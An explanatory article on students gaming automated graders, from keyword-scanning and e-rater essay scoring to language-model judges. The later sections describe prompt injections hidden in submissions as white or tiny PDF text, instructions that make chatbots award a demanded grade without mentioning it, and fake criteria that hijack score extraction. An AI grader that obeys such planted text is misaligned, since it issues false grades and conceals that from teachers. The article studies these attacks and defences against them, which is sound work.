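# How students game automated graders that use language models, and what this means for grading systems

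## How automated graders work and where they can be gamed

Automated grading uses software to mark student work. In programming courses, it has long meant running a student's code on known inputs and comparing the results with the correct ones. Large language models can read prose as well as code and follow written instructions, so schools and universities now also use them to mark essays, short answers and the parts of programming assignments that such tests cannot check, such as whether a student has drawn a sensible conclusion from a chart.

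Automated graders are attractive because they can handle large classes. In *Introducing Students to AI Evaluators* (2024), the instructor of a data science course at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras describes classes of over 1,000 students a term, too many to mark by hand. Multiple-choice answers were too easy to guess, and automatic tests took effort to rewrite each time. Automated graders can save time in small classes too. In *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) used a language model to grade the homework of 23 machine-learning students for about $2.41. Grading it by hand would take an instructor an estimated ten hours.

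Most automated graders have the same few parts. The *submission* is everything a student hands in, including comments, metadata and text a human reader cannot see. The *rubric* is the written list of criteria and marks. A *code check* is a deterministic test of the submission, such as a unit test that calls one of the student's functions with a known input, or a check that a file exists. A *model judge* is a language model that receives the rubric and the submission and returns a score or verdict. The *scoring script* is the program that runs the code checks, calls the model judge, extracts the judge's score and records the grade.

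### Specification gaming and proxies

Specification gaming means satisfying the rule that produces the score without doing what the rule's author wanted to reward. A simple example is a function that looks up the right answers to the test inputs in a table instead of computing them. Handing in a classmate's correct program is cheating but not specification gaming, because the program works and the score describes it accurately.

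Gaming is possible because a grader rarely measures the quality its users care about. Ellis Page, who started a project at the University of Connecticut in December 1964 to grade essays by computer, coined two words for this distinction in the 1960s. Page's *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* defines a "trin" as a quality of intrinsic interest to a human judge, and a "prox" as something a computer can measure that approximates the trin or correlates with it. For example, a program can measure the proportion of uncommon words, by checking each word against a list of common ones, as a prox for aptness of word choice. Graders use a prox, now called a proxy, when they cannot measure a quality directly.

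Page's program counted 30 proxes in each of 272 school essays and weighted them to predict the ratings of at least four teachers. The weighted total correlated at 0.71 with those ratings, and in a separate trial the computer's marks agreed with four human judges about as well as the judges agreed with one another. But the students had written the essays for teachers. A student who knows that uncommon words earn marks can raise the score by adding some, though the prose will be no more apt and may be less so. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, a critique of later essay-scoring software, bases its argument on this point.

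Newer graders still depend on proxies. They use passed tests as a proxy for a correct program, or a model's verdict as a proxy for a careful teacher's. The quality of these proxies varies widely, even when nobody is trying to cheat. Hajizada and colleagues regraded nine archived lab assessments and found correlations of between 0.73 and 0.98 with the original staff marks for their preferred model. *Mark My Works* (Qiu, Azimi and Lensky, 2026) compared a system that combines unit tests and model judgement with tutors' marks on 79 engineering submissions and found no significant correlation (−0.177).

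### One submission, stage by stage

When the submission is a notebook, a file that mixes code, its printed output, charts and prose, the scoring script first has to parse it. The parser that Hajizada and colleagues built finds each question by its heading and sorts what follows into prose, code, output and figures. Honest students can lose marks at this stage. When Qiu and colleagues put 120 submissions through their system, 41 did not get to the end and received a provisional zero until someone could look at them. A dishonest student can exploit this stage because they control every character in the file, and some of those characters may be invisible on the page but readable by a program. Students can also tamper with the saved output. Hajizada and colleagues keep it as submitted so that the judge can check the student's conclusions against their own numbers, but a notebook is an editable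 text file, and a student could type in a lower error than the code produced.

The code checks come next. In *Autograder+* (2025), a program for giving feedback on code, the script loads the submission with a file of test cases, inspects the code without running it, and then runs whatever is structurally sound. At this point the student controls how a running program behaves. The program can detect the tests and answer only those. It can also affect the system it runs on, because it has whatever permissions the scoring script has given it. The Madras instructor recounts in *A Post-mortem Of Hacking Automated Project Evaluation* that one student's code sent out the instructor's API key, the password that lets a script call a paid language model.

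The script then builds a prompt for the model judge. *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator* (Chiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical template, used in a course of 1,028 students at National Taiwan University. It contains the task instructions, the grading criteria and procedure, a slot for the submission, the score range, and the required format for the judge's answer. Anything the student puts in the slot can influence the score, whether it is a better argument, a longer one, flattery or a direct order to the judge.

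Code gives students extra room for text aimed at the grader. *The Compliance Paradox* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) points out that a compiler, which turns source code into something a machine can run, discards comments and treats variable names as arbitrary labels, while a language model processes the whole file as meaningful text. A student can therefore address the model judge in a comment without changing the result of any code check.

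The judge writes a reply, usually giving its reasons before its verdict. The grader in *Hacking LLMs*, another of the Madras instructor's accounts, had to cite code for and against each criterion, then answer true or false, preferring false when unsure. The instructor chose this order on the grounds that a judge that gives its verdict first goes on to justify it. Although the judge writes the reply, it tends to quote the work it is grading, so a student's words can appear there too.

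A program must extract the score from the judge's reply. Chiang and colleagues told the judge to end with a fixed phrase and the score, and used a pattern search to find it. One student submitted only a request for that phrase with full marks. The judge sometimes repeated the request in its reply, and the program recorded the score in the repeated text as the grade. Over 20 gradings, this submission averaged 8.5 out of 10, with scores from 0 to 10. Another student appended a new criterion with its own scale and received 94 on all 20 gradings of an assignment with a maximum score of 10.

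Better extraction prevents some of this. Hajizada and colleagues make the model return its score in a fixed data field, retry if the reply is malformed, and force the number into the permitted range. Forcing the range would have turned the 94 into a 10, which is still undeserved full marks. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *This is an Excellent Paper*, used a second language model to find the number. This works on untidy replies, but if a reply quotes the student, the second model also receives the student's words.

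When a grader simply adds marks from different sources, students can game the total by pursuing whichever marks are easiest to get. Many designers split the rubric into small pieces. The Madras instructor turned a single mark for code structure into five yes/no questions, and Qiu and colleagues broke a 100-point rubric into 24 separately marked modules. Splitting limits how many marks a wrong verdict can affect. It protects less against injected text if a single prompt contains all the questions, because one injected sentence can then influence every verdict. Qiu and colleagues reduce this risk somewhat by sending each module only the material it needs. For example, the module on interpreting a model's parameters receives the parameters and the student's explanation of them.

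Last, the grade goes into a grade book. In the course that Hajizada and colleagues taught, staff reviewed every score before release and could change it. In the Taiwan course, students graded their own work with the model judge and submitted the reply they wanted to count. The Madras instructor kept the marks in files on the machine that ran the students' programs. *A Post-mortem Of Hacking Automated Project Evaluation* describes how one of those programs fetched a script that rewrote the marks. The instructor lost more than a day rerunning all the evaluations.

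### Instructions and evidence in one stream

Most of these weaknesses also occur in other software, and careful engineering can fix them. The slot in the prompt that holds the student's essay is harder to secure. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it produces a reply by predicting each token from all the tokens before it. The rubric, the request for a score and the student's essay all reach the model as parts of the same sequence.

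Developers use tags to divide that sequence into roles, such as the system's operator, the user and outside tools. Each role has a rank, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. The model should give the operator's text priority over the user's, and treat text from tools as information, never as instructions. However, the tags are themselves tokens, and a model follows them only as far as it has been trained to. Grading templates often put the rubric and the essay in one prompt under the same role, so there may be no tag to separate them. In *Important** You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) tested graders that placed the student's answer in the middle of the prompt, which they describe as common practice.

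A prompt injection is text inside a submission that a model judge follows as an instruction instead of assessing as evidence. It resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and a carelessly written site executes it. Sites can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the user's data separately, so that the database engine can never interpret data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no such cure exists for language models because inside them "there is only ever ‘next token’". The article's example is a CV with a hidden instruction for a recruiter's model to approve the candidate for interview, and a student can hide an instruction for the grader in an essay in the same way.

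Designers can still make such attacks harder. Hajizada and colleagues wrap the student's text in boundary markers and neutralise any copy of those markers inside it, so that a student cannot fake the end of the answer and then add text that appears to come from the examiner. The model still has to process the student's text, and its construction does not guarantee that it will treat that text only as evidence.

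### What the student knows and can do

How much a student can game an automated grader depends largely on whether they can see the rubric, see their score, resubmit, and have code executed.

Li and colleagues assume that the attacker is a student who submits once, sees only the final score, and knows neither the rubric nor the model behind the grader. Such a student cannot tailor an attack to the question and has to rely on one piece of text that works anywhere. The researchers argue that this is the realistic case for examinations, and they criticise earlier research for assuming that attackers know the questions or details of the system.

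Some real courses have been far more open. Chiang and colleagues published their grading prompts, showed students the judge's full replies, and gave each student enough free daily quota for about 80 gradings over a two-week assignment. They let students choose which grading counted because they did not want to handle score disputes by hand in such a large class. In a survey at the end of the semester, more than half of the electrical engineering and computer science students said it would be unacceptable to have access to neither the prompt nor the judge.

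Seeing the rubric helps even a student who would never think to give the grader instructions, because the submission can simply repeat the criteria and claim to meet them. Seeing the score alone helps less than one might expect. When Li and colleagues had a second language model refine an attack using only scores, the results were weaker and less consistent than those of their hand-written attacks. They attributed this to scores not showing why an attempt failed. A written explanation would help an attacker more than a score, just as it helps an honest student more.

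Resubmitting work can raise a student's grade without any attack on the grader. Hajizada and colleagues graded the same 23 notebooks five times with each of four models. With gpt-4.1, 65.2% of students got the same total every time, but with gpt-5 only 13.0% did, and one student's totals differed by 5 points. A student who is allowed to keep the best of several grades benefits from this variation. If a judge wrongly gives full marks 5% of the time and each try is independent, the chance of at least one undeserved top mark in 80 tries is 1 − 0.95⁸⁰, or about 98%. About 150 students in the Taiwan course remarked on this randomness, and one compared regrading to a slot machine.

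Sahoo and colleagues studied judges that read code without running it, so the worst a student could do was trick them into giving a wrong score. A grader that runs submissions also exposes its keys, its stored marks and the machine it runs on.

### Measuring a successful manipulation

In an invented assignment worth 100 marks, the pass mark is 50. Each of ten tests is worth 6 marks, and a model judge awards 5 marks for each of eight yes/no criteria that the submission meets. A weak submission passes two tests, for 12 marks, and meets three criteria, for 15, so it should get 27. If the student adds text that leads the judge to answer yes to all eight, the judge awards 40 marks instead of 15, and the submission passes with 52.

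The margin is small. Seven yes answers would have given the student 47, and a submission that had passed only one test could have scored at most 46 with the judge's points.

Researchers describe such results with three measures. The attack success rate is the share of manipulated submissions whose score rises by enough to meet the study's threshold. Li and colleagues count any rise, while Sahoo and colleagues count only rises of more than 15% of the total marks. The score gain is the average rise in marks from a manipulation, which Li and colleagues express as a share of each question's scale and Wanjura and colleagues in percentage points. False certification is a passing grade for work that should have failed. The table shows how these definitions apply to the weak submission, depending on how many criteria the judge grants.

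| Criteria granted | Total mark | Rise | Success if any rise counts | Success above 15 marks | False certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (deserved) | 27 | 0 | no | no | no |
| 4 | 32 | 5 | yes | no | no |
| 6 | 42 | 15 | yes | no | no |
| 7 | 47 | 20 | yes | yes | no |
| 8 | 52 | 25 | yes | yes | yes |

Two studies of the same grader could thus report different success rates. The lower threshold also picks up noise, because an unstable judge will raise some scores on a second grading even without manipulation. The average score gain doesn't show how the gains are distributed. An attack that lifts two submissions in ten by 25 marks and leaves the rest unchanged has an average gain of 5 marks, the same as an attack that lifts all ten by 5. This is why Li and colleagues report both figures.

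False certification, in which manipulation gives failing work a passing grade, is the closest to what a school has to worry about. Sahoo and colleagues note that a rise from 45 to 55 turns a fail into a pass, while a rise from 85 to 95 does not, so their severity measure adds a penalty for crossing the pass mark. The measure treats the judge's score for the original code as correct, so any error in that score also affects the measured severity.

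Most published figures describe the model judge alone, but a course mark may also include other components. In the invented assignment, full manipulation raises the judge's mark from 15 to 40 out of 40, an increase of 62.5 percentage points. This raises the student's total by 25 percentage points.

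## Keywords, length and rare words in earlier grading software

Students gamed automated graders before schools began using large language models to mark work. The earlier software could not follow instructions, so students raised their marks by adding whatever it counted, such as keywords, extra length or rare words.

### Full marks for a list of keywords

In 2020 Lazare Simmons, a 12-year-old in Los Angeles, got 50 out of 100 on the first assignment for his seventh-grade history class. His school district had moved entirely online because of the pandemic, and the class used Edgenuity, a commercial platform that supplied the lessons and graded the work. His mother, Dana Simmons, a history professor at the University of California, at first thought a strict teacher had given the grade. Then Lazare told her that it had appeared less than a second after he submitted his answers, too quickly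 for a teacher to have read them. Monica Chin reported the case in The Verge, and Low (2020) reposted the article in *Covid-Strapped Schools Are Using AI To Grade*.

Edgenuity displayed the correct answers at the end of each assignment. Simmons studied them and guessed that the software was scanning for keywords. From then on, Lazare answered every short-answer question with two long sentences followed by a list of words that might be relevant. For a question about how Constantinople's location helped the Byzantine Empire, his list included wealth, caravan, ship, India, China and Middle East. He usually took the words from the article or video the question was about. He began to score 100 on every assignment.

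Edgenuity did not reply to Chin, but its website confirmed the guess. According to the website text quoted in The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm*, an answer to some questions earned zero if it had none of the keywords and 100% if it had at least one. On other questions, the mark depended on how many keywords the answer contained. Neither rule, as published, deducted marks for irrelevant words, so adding a word could raise a score but never lower it, and a student who was unsure did best by listing every word that might be a keyword.

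Other students found easier ways to include keywords. Two pupils at different high schools pasted the question itself into the answer box, assuming it would contain some of them, and one got full credit "pretty much every time". Another student found lists of the expected keywords online but used only three in each answer, because a perfect score might look suspicious. Some graders guard against pasted questions. The Ohio Department of Education's *Machine Scoring FAQs* says that an answer that is mostly copied text can get zero, and that as a rule at least 30% of it must be the student's own writing.

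More than 20,000 schools used Edgenuity, though a developer familiar with the platform estimated that short answers made up less than 5% of its course content. Chin spoke to only eight students, so it is unclear how common the trick was. Teachers could read the answers and change the marks, but most of these students had never seen a teacher do so. Simmons was pleased that her son had learned to game an algorithm, but worried that he was getting an A+ because his parents had graduate degrees and an interest in technology.

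### How feature-based essay scoring works

Edgenuity's keywords were a crude proxy for content, whereas software for scoring essays has relied more on form. The best-documented example is e-rater, made by the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American company behind the GRE graduate admissions test and the TOEFL test of English as a foreign language.

A program of this kind measures a fixed set of features in the essay, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

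predicted score = w₀ + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Here each f is a feature, such as average word length, and each w is its weight. Developers choose the weights by linear regression, which brings the predicted scores as close as possible to the scores human readers gave a large collection of essays. Page's program of the 1960s worked the same way.

*Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) lists the nine features that the 2014 version of e-rater used: errors in grammar, usage and mechanics; correct use of prepositions and common word combinations; sentence variety; organization; development; vocabulary sophistication; and word length. Some features measured less than their names suggest. According to *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, the program derived organization and development from the number of paragraphs or similar units and their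 average length. It treated rarer words as more sophisticated, whether or not they made sense in the sentence. Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023) cite a finding that an essay's content explained only 1% to 6% of the variation in scores from Criterion, a classroom product based on e-rater.

In ordinary essays, these features correlate with quality because people who write well under time pressure also tend to write more and know more words. But in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Les Perelman, a former director of writing programs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares relying on them to judging how well read people are by the books in their houses, even though interior decorators can buy books by the foot.

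### Top marks for gibberish

Defenders of automated scoring used to reply that expert writers could fool the software but students could not. Perelman tested this claim with a program less intelligent than any student. In 2014 he and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel and Damien Jiang of MIT and Milo Beckman of Harvard, wrote the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, meeting once a week for four weeks. The user enters one to three keywords, and the program produces an essay of about 500 words in grammatical-looking sentences full of long, rare words. One essay includes the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

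Perelman's team tested BABEL's essays on the four scoring engines it could access: e-rater, LightSide, EASE (which MIT developed for the online course provider edX) and My Access, a classroom version of Vantage Technologies' IntelliMetric. Perelman says all four gave them high scores, but he gives individual figures only for e-rater. Pearson refused to let him test its Intelligent Essay Assessor.

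The e-rater scores came from a website where candidates could pay to practise for the GRE. Each practice test had two essays, one arguing for a position and one analysing somebody else's argument. Perelman, in *BABEL Generator*, lists the results for 38 essays, 19 of each kind, on a scale from 1 to 6:

| Score from e-rater | Number of BABEL essays |
|---|---|
| 6 | 16 |
| 5 | 18 |
| 4 | 4 |

The average score was 5.3, and longer essays tended to score higher. Fourteen of the 21 essays with at least 950 words got a 6, compared with 2 of the 17 shorter ones, and the four shortest essays got the four lowest scores. Perelman had got close to the site's 1,000-word limit by generating two essays from the same keywords and shuffling their paragraphs together at random, which did not visibly lower the scores. The software rejected one essay, of 1,071 words, as too long to score accurately.

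BABEL's essays would have scored lower on the real GRE than on the practice site, which used e-rater alone. On the real test, a human reader also scored each essay. If the two scores closely agreed, ETS averaged them. Otherwise a second person read the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores, which would have been very low for gibberish.

### The ETS detector and the good-faith defence

Cahill and colleagues, two of whom worked at ETS, confirmed the weakness on a larger scale. They generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays for 100 questions from the GRE-style tests, a test for future teachers and a test of English proficiency. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. Its filters, called advisories, were meant to flag problems such as repetition or straying off topic, but they flagged none of the BABEL essays. A 2016 version, with new features for grammaticality, coherence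 and use of sources, gave more 3s on some of the tasks, but the researchers still judged the scores much higher than the essays deserved.

The researchers then trained a program to tell BABEL essays from real ones, using the same features as e-rater. They chose real essays with e-rater scores similar to those of the BABEL essays, so that the program could not separate the two groups just by picking out high marks. On a test set of 21,851 BABEL essays and 19,409 real ones, it classified every essay correctly.

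The detector could identify BABEL essays because their vocabulary was so rare that their values for that feature did not overlap at all with those of real essays. The scoring formula cannot flag such extreme values, because in a linear formula more of a rewarded feature always raises the score. The detector instead learned the range of values found in real students' essays.

A detector is useful only if it avoids flagging honest candidates' essays. Cahill and colleagues ran theirs on 434,656 real exam essays, and it flagged 90, or about one in 4,800. Human readers had given 89 of these the lowest score of 1 or judged them unscorable, and had given the other a 2. A flagged essay would go to another human reader, so wrongly flagging one would do little harm.

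The researchers also tried a more general test for nonsense. They represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words with related meanings, and averaged the similarity of all pairs of words in an essay. On opinion essays from the English test, BABEL averaged 0.093 and real candidates 0.132, and their scores barely overlapped. On essays summarising two sources, real candidates averaged only 0.103 and the scores overlapped considerably. This makes the general test less reliable than the detector, but it does not depend on BABEL's particular habits.

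In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020), Perelman replied that ETS had solved a problem that did not exist, because BABEL was a research tool that no candidate could run in an examination room. Candidates could, however, memorise rare words and pad their paragraphs, and e-rater still rewarded both. He added that, by ETS's own figures, the newer version of e-rater still gave high scores to gibberish without the detector.

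Both sides therefore agreed that no student would hand in a BABEL essay. Cahill and colleagues saw BABEL as an extreme case, which a filter could handle while researchers worked on better features. They doubted that a little nonsense would raise a score. In an earlier ETS study they cite, researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of the scores did not change. Perelman objected that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay.

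The dispute is about whether a grader has to be accurate only for essays that students write in good faith. The detector was designed to find essays like BABEL's, so the few flags it raised in real examinations are limited evidence that nearly all students write in good faith. Cahill and colleagues accept that essays mixing some nonsense with reasonable text may be harder to identify. A candidate who padded a sensible essay could easily have escaped notice.

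Coaching seems to have affected real scores. ETS researchers found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human readers did. One explanation they offered was that coaching schools taught candidates to memorise long passages, which human readers marked down for being somewhat off topic but e-rater scored highly for being grammatical. Perelman recalls a batch of placement essays at Brooklyn College in which the writers used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. These students may well have thought they were following good advice, so bad faith is hard to distinguish from test preparation.

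The good-faith defence is most convincing when a person also reads the essay. Suppose a human reader gives an essay 4 and padding raises e-rater's score from 4 to 5. If ETS counts a one-point difference as close agreement, the candidate's average rises by half a point. On Edgenuity, by contrast, several students got full marks by submitting an obvious list of keywords.

### Neural scorers that do not follow instructions

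Newer scorers replace hand-picked features with a neural network. Developers train it on answers that people have already marked, and it learns which patterns go with high marks. It outputs only a score or a label such as "correct". An instruction to give full marks may shift the score, as any other sentence may, but the network is not trained to follow instructions.

An essay scorer built on a neural language model can still learn to reward length. In 2025 Ravindran and Choi tested one built on the model DeBERTa by repeating the full text of each essay. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, report that this raised scores by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 1 to 6. In a study published in 2001, experts whom ETS had invited to trick e-rater also succeeded by repeating paragraphs.

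Students can find such weaknesses without technical knowledge. For *Fooling it*, Filighera, Steuer and Rensing let students on an educational technology course in Darmstadt try to trick a short-answer grader in 2020. The students knew only that the grader used BERT, an earlier relative of DeBERTa, and saw only its label for each answer. They had a week and could earn bonus points for reporting interesting mistakes. The grader accepted 44 (13.4%) of the 328 answers that the researchers classed as plainly incorrect. The researchers regard this figure as a minimum because students usually stopped once they had found a method that worked.

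Six of the 14 students who commented on the grader noticed that it reacted to keywords. For a question about why a seed's root grows first, the reference answer was that the root takes up water for the plant. The grader accepted "plant water" and also "Because Chewbacca eats plant water". Students also got a wrong answer accepted by putting "None exists" in front of it. One student instead tried to run code on the researchers' server. The grader also rejected many honest answers, accepting only 130 of the 262 correct ones.

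Attackers can also alter a wrong answer more discreetly, by inserting adjectives and adverbs where they would naturally go. This lowered the accuracy of graders built on the language models BERT and T5 by 10 to 22 percentage points. People found the altered answers less natural but were not significantly more likely to suspect cheating. A teacher skimming the answers would therefore be less likely to notice the added words than a list of keywords.

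### Three strategies in a medical examination

The clearest test of defences for a neural grader comes from medical education. In *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied ACTA, a system that marks short answers as correct or incorrect. A typical question describes a patient and asks for the diagnosis. ACTA converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, finds the most similar answer among those people have already marked, and gives the new answer the same mark if the two are similar enough.

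The researchers had 36,735 answers to 71 questions from an examination used by medical schools in the United States and Canada. They simulated three ways a student who did not know the answer might try to get credit: copying words from the patient description, summarising it, or giving the correct answer together with plausible wrong ones. Under the examination's rules, such mixed answers are incorrect.

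None of the simulated answers deserved credit, so the attack success rate is the share that ACTA accepted. ACTA accepted 6.1% of the copied words, 18.9% of the summaries and 43.5% of the mixed answers. A mixed answer contains the right diagnosis, which brings it close to the correct answers in ACTA's collection. This is the same tactic as Lazare's list of keywords, although the student has to know enough medicine to include the right diagnosis among the guesses.

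As a defence, the researchers added examples of gaming to the training data, labelled as incorrect. In one experiment they trained ACTA on examples of all three strategies. In another they trained it on two and tested it on the third, to see whether it could detect a strategy that was not in its training data. They also gave GPT-4, a large language model, 100 answers of each kind, along with the question but nothing else.

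| Strategy | ACTA before defences | Trained on all three strategies | Trained only on the other two | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words copied from the description | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 11% |
| Summary of the description | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 3% |
| Right and wrong answers together | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 1% |

Training on examples of a strategy sharply reduced its success. Training only on the other strategies protected against summaries and mixed answers, but not against copied words. How much training helps against an unfamiliar strategy therefore depends on how closely it resembles the familiar ones, and a school cannot know in advance what students will think of. Combining ACTA's verdict with those of four models trained on medical text reduced the success rates of strategies included in training a little further, to between 1.4% and 3.5%. For strategies left out of training,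 the combination helped against copied words and summaries but not against mixed answers, 6.8% of which were still accepted by the better of the two combination methods.

These defences did not make ACTA noticeably worse at marking honest work. Its F1 score on real answers stayed at about 0.98 out of 1. This score falls when a grader accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones. However, the gaming was simulated, and real students might combine strategies or choose words more cleverly than a random sampler.

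### From counting words to reading them

Without any special training, GPT-4 did much better than the undefended ACTA on mixed answers, presumably because it could recognize that the student had named several diseases. It did worse on copied words. When the researchers examined its mistakes, they found that it sometimes worked out the diagnosis from the question and then gave the student credit for it, an error possible only for a grader that can answer the question itself.

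Walsh and Ivan found that the old tricks had lost much of their force against a scorer built on models from the GPT-5 family. Their test asks students how they would handle difficult situations, such as a quarrel between the leaders of a group project. The language models look for relevant features in the answer, and a regression formula turns these into a score from 1 to 5. The researchers altered 545 answers, which averaged only 54 words, and scored them again:

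| Change to the answer | Average words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 |
| A second copy of the answer | 107.4 | 2.82 |
| A sentence naming the skill being tested | 61.6 | 3.09 |
| A restatement of the scenario | 95.7 | 3.12 |
| A stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 66.0 | 3.28 |

Duplication now lowered scores, and padding made no difference. The stock sentence helped slightly, perhaps because it gives some indication of how the student would behave. Off-topic answers also scored badly, with the average falling to 1.69 when the researchers paired answers with questions about another skill.

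Both researchers work for Acuity Insights, the company that runs the test, and they examined only this one system. Many model judges do rate longer answers more highly, so the result can't be assumed to hold for language models in general. An earlier study, described by Cahill and colleagues, compared three short-answer scorers and found that their weaknesses differed greatly. Nobody could have predicted those differences from the scorers' design alone, so a school would have to test the grader it uses.

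Walsh and Ivan did not include any text that told the models what score to give. E-rater would have counted such a sentence as a few more words, but a language model may follow it. This makes gaming easier in one respect, because a student needs no knowledge of the subject to write an instruction to award full marks, and can use the same one in every assignment. Lazare had to find new keywords for every question, and a medical student giving a mixed answer has to know which diseases are plausible.

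## Instructions hidden in the answer

A student can easily give a model judge instructions by writing them in the submission, because the scoring script copies the submission into the judge's prompt. If a teacher may also look at the work, the student has to hide the instructions, which can be as simple as changing the colour of the text.

### How white text in a PDF reaches the judge

*When AI Is Fooled* (2025) describes a plausible exam in which students write their answers in a word processor on computers with no internet connection, then upload them. The teacher downloads the documents and gives them to a chatbot, along with the marking criteria and a sample answer. A dishonest student types an instruction to the chatbot in the answer and hides it by making the text white or shrinking it to a single line of tiny characters. The researchers chose this attack because it requires only cutting,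 pasting and basic formatting.

If the student saves the answer as a PDF, the file stores the text as drawing commands, which set the colour, font, size and position and list the characters to draw. A PDF viewer carries out all the commands, so it draws white characters on a white page and the teacher sees a blank space. A text-extraction program reads the same commands but keeps only the characters, so the white sentence looks like any other sentence in the extracted text.

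Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, call this step flattening and point out that it discards the evidence that anyone hid the text. A sentence in white text is suspicious mainly because of its color, so a filter that receives only the extracted text has to rely on the wording.

The scoring script then joins the extracted text to the grading instructions. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this operation as

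F(p‖d)

where p is the developer's prompt, d is the user's data, ‖ joins the two strings end to end, and F is the model. In a grader, p contains the rubric and d the essay, along with any instructions hidden in it.

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone tricks it into using its authority on their behalf. A model judge fits this description because it has the authority to award marks, which the student lacks. David C does not expect the problem to be fully solved, and advises designers to limit the damage that a confused model can do.

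Whether white text reaches the grading model depends on how the software reads the file. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) put an instruction into research papers in black, white or tiny text and gave the PDFs to several common tools. ChatGPT, the extraction library PyMuPDF and Mistral's document reader all picked up the white and tiny text. Google's Gemini website did not, and neither did Mistral's reader when Keuper gave it an image of the page instead of the PDF. Character recognition can find only the text that is visible in an image.

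Some services now use both methods. According to the developer documentation page *File inputs*, OpenAI's newer models receive the extracted text of a PDF together with an image of each page. Anthropic's *PDF support* describes the same arrangement for Claude. The judge then receives the white sentence in the text and a blank space in the image. It could notice the mismatch, but the process doesn't require it to compare the two. OpenAI's service extracts only the text from a Word document, so the judge has no image to compare it with.

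Even the same model can receive the same PDF in different forms. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, one interface sends Claude only the extracted text unless the developer turns on citations. Anthropic estimates that a three-page PDF takes about 1,000 tokens as text alone and about 7,000 with images. A school that pays by the token therefore has a reason to choose the text-only mode, even though it gives the grading model less evidence.

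White text is only one way to hide instructions. To test detectors, Thienpreecha and Subramanian generated 9,774 PDFs with hidden instructions. Some placed the text beyond the edge of the page or in a PDF mode that draws nothing, while others used faint lettering or scattered fragments. They also cite research on altered fonts, which make the characters on the page differ from the ones a program extracts. Reading the page as an image removes invisible text, but it may not remove faint text that software can read and a tired teacher overlooks.

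Both graders and the people they grade have used this trick. AfroTech reports that a professor at Alcorn State University in Mississippi hid a word in white text in a midterm question. When students pasted the question into a chatbot, the hidden word was included and turned up in their essays. By the professor's count, 32 of 35 students failed part of the exam. *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, on Schneier on Security, reports that 17 research papers were found to contain hidden instructions for any AI reviewer to be positive.

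In the preliminary tests for *When AI Is Fooled*, a bare demand for a grade did not always produce a convincing result. Sometimes the comments did not match the grade demanded, and some chatbots remarked that they had given the mark as requested. The researchers added wording to make the comments fit the grade, give the demand priority over the other students' answers, weaken the teacher's instructions and stop the chatbot from mentioning the demand. With these additions, all six chatbots they tested were vulnerable. The researchers could improve their text because they saw the chatbots' replies, but a student who uploads an exam answer once and sees only a grade cannot.

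### The Taiwan course of spring 2024

Students at National Taiwan University had much better conditions for experimenting, because they ran the model judge themselves and chose which of its replies to hand in. Their course, Introduction to Generative AI, had 1,028 students and used the judge for six of its ten assignments. The judge was GPT-4-turbo, which is several generations old as of 2026, so the success rates are dated.

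The students put their instructions to the judge in plain view. Submissions were plain text, so they could not hide them with white lettering or tiny fonts, but they had no need to, because the score did not depend on a teacher reading the work.

In an end-of-semester survey, 47% of students said they had tried to manipulate the judge on at least one assignment. The share was 51% among engineering and computer science students and 27% among liberal arts students. Students reported attempts on all six assignments, most often on homework 2, where 44% said they had tried.

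These rates probably overstate what an ordinary course should expect. The course was about generative AI, and because Chiang and colleagues thought students should learn about the judge's weaknesses, they did not forbid manipulation. Students had free access to the judge and nothing to lose by trying. They had little reason to lie in the survey, though, and a later automatic check of homework 2 also found a rate of about 44%. The liberal arts figure may be a better guide to other courses, although those students had also chosen a course on AI. More than a quarter of them tried, so manipulation was not limited to students with technical training.

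Chiang and colleagues counted attempts in their survey but do not report how many students got their final mark this way. Not everyone who tried was avoiding the work. Some students complained that the judge never seemed to give the highest score, however good the submission, and said they had to trick it to get one.

### Five submissions, graded twenty times each

For the English part of homework 2, students had to use a language model to write an essay on whether AI will replace humans in most areas of work. The judge scored it out of 10. The essay appeared near the end of the judge's prompt, followed by a final instruction to disregard any changes to the criteria. Chiang and colleagues published five manipulated submissions, with the students' consent, and graded each 20 times.

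| What the submission did | Average score | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the judge to state full marks | 8.5 | 3.7 | 0 and 10 | Scoring script |
| Added a criterion that a single word would meet | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0 and 10 | Model judge |
| Added an easy second task, with answers | 10 | 0 | 10 and 10 | Model judge |
| Asked the judge to write the essay | 6.3 | 4.8 | 0 and 10 | Model judge |
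| Added a criterion with its own scale | 94 | 0 | 94 and 94 | Both |

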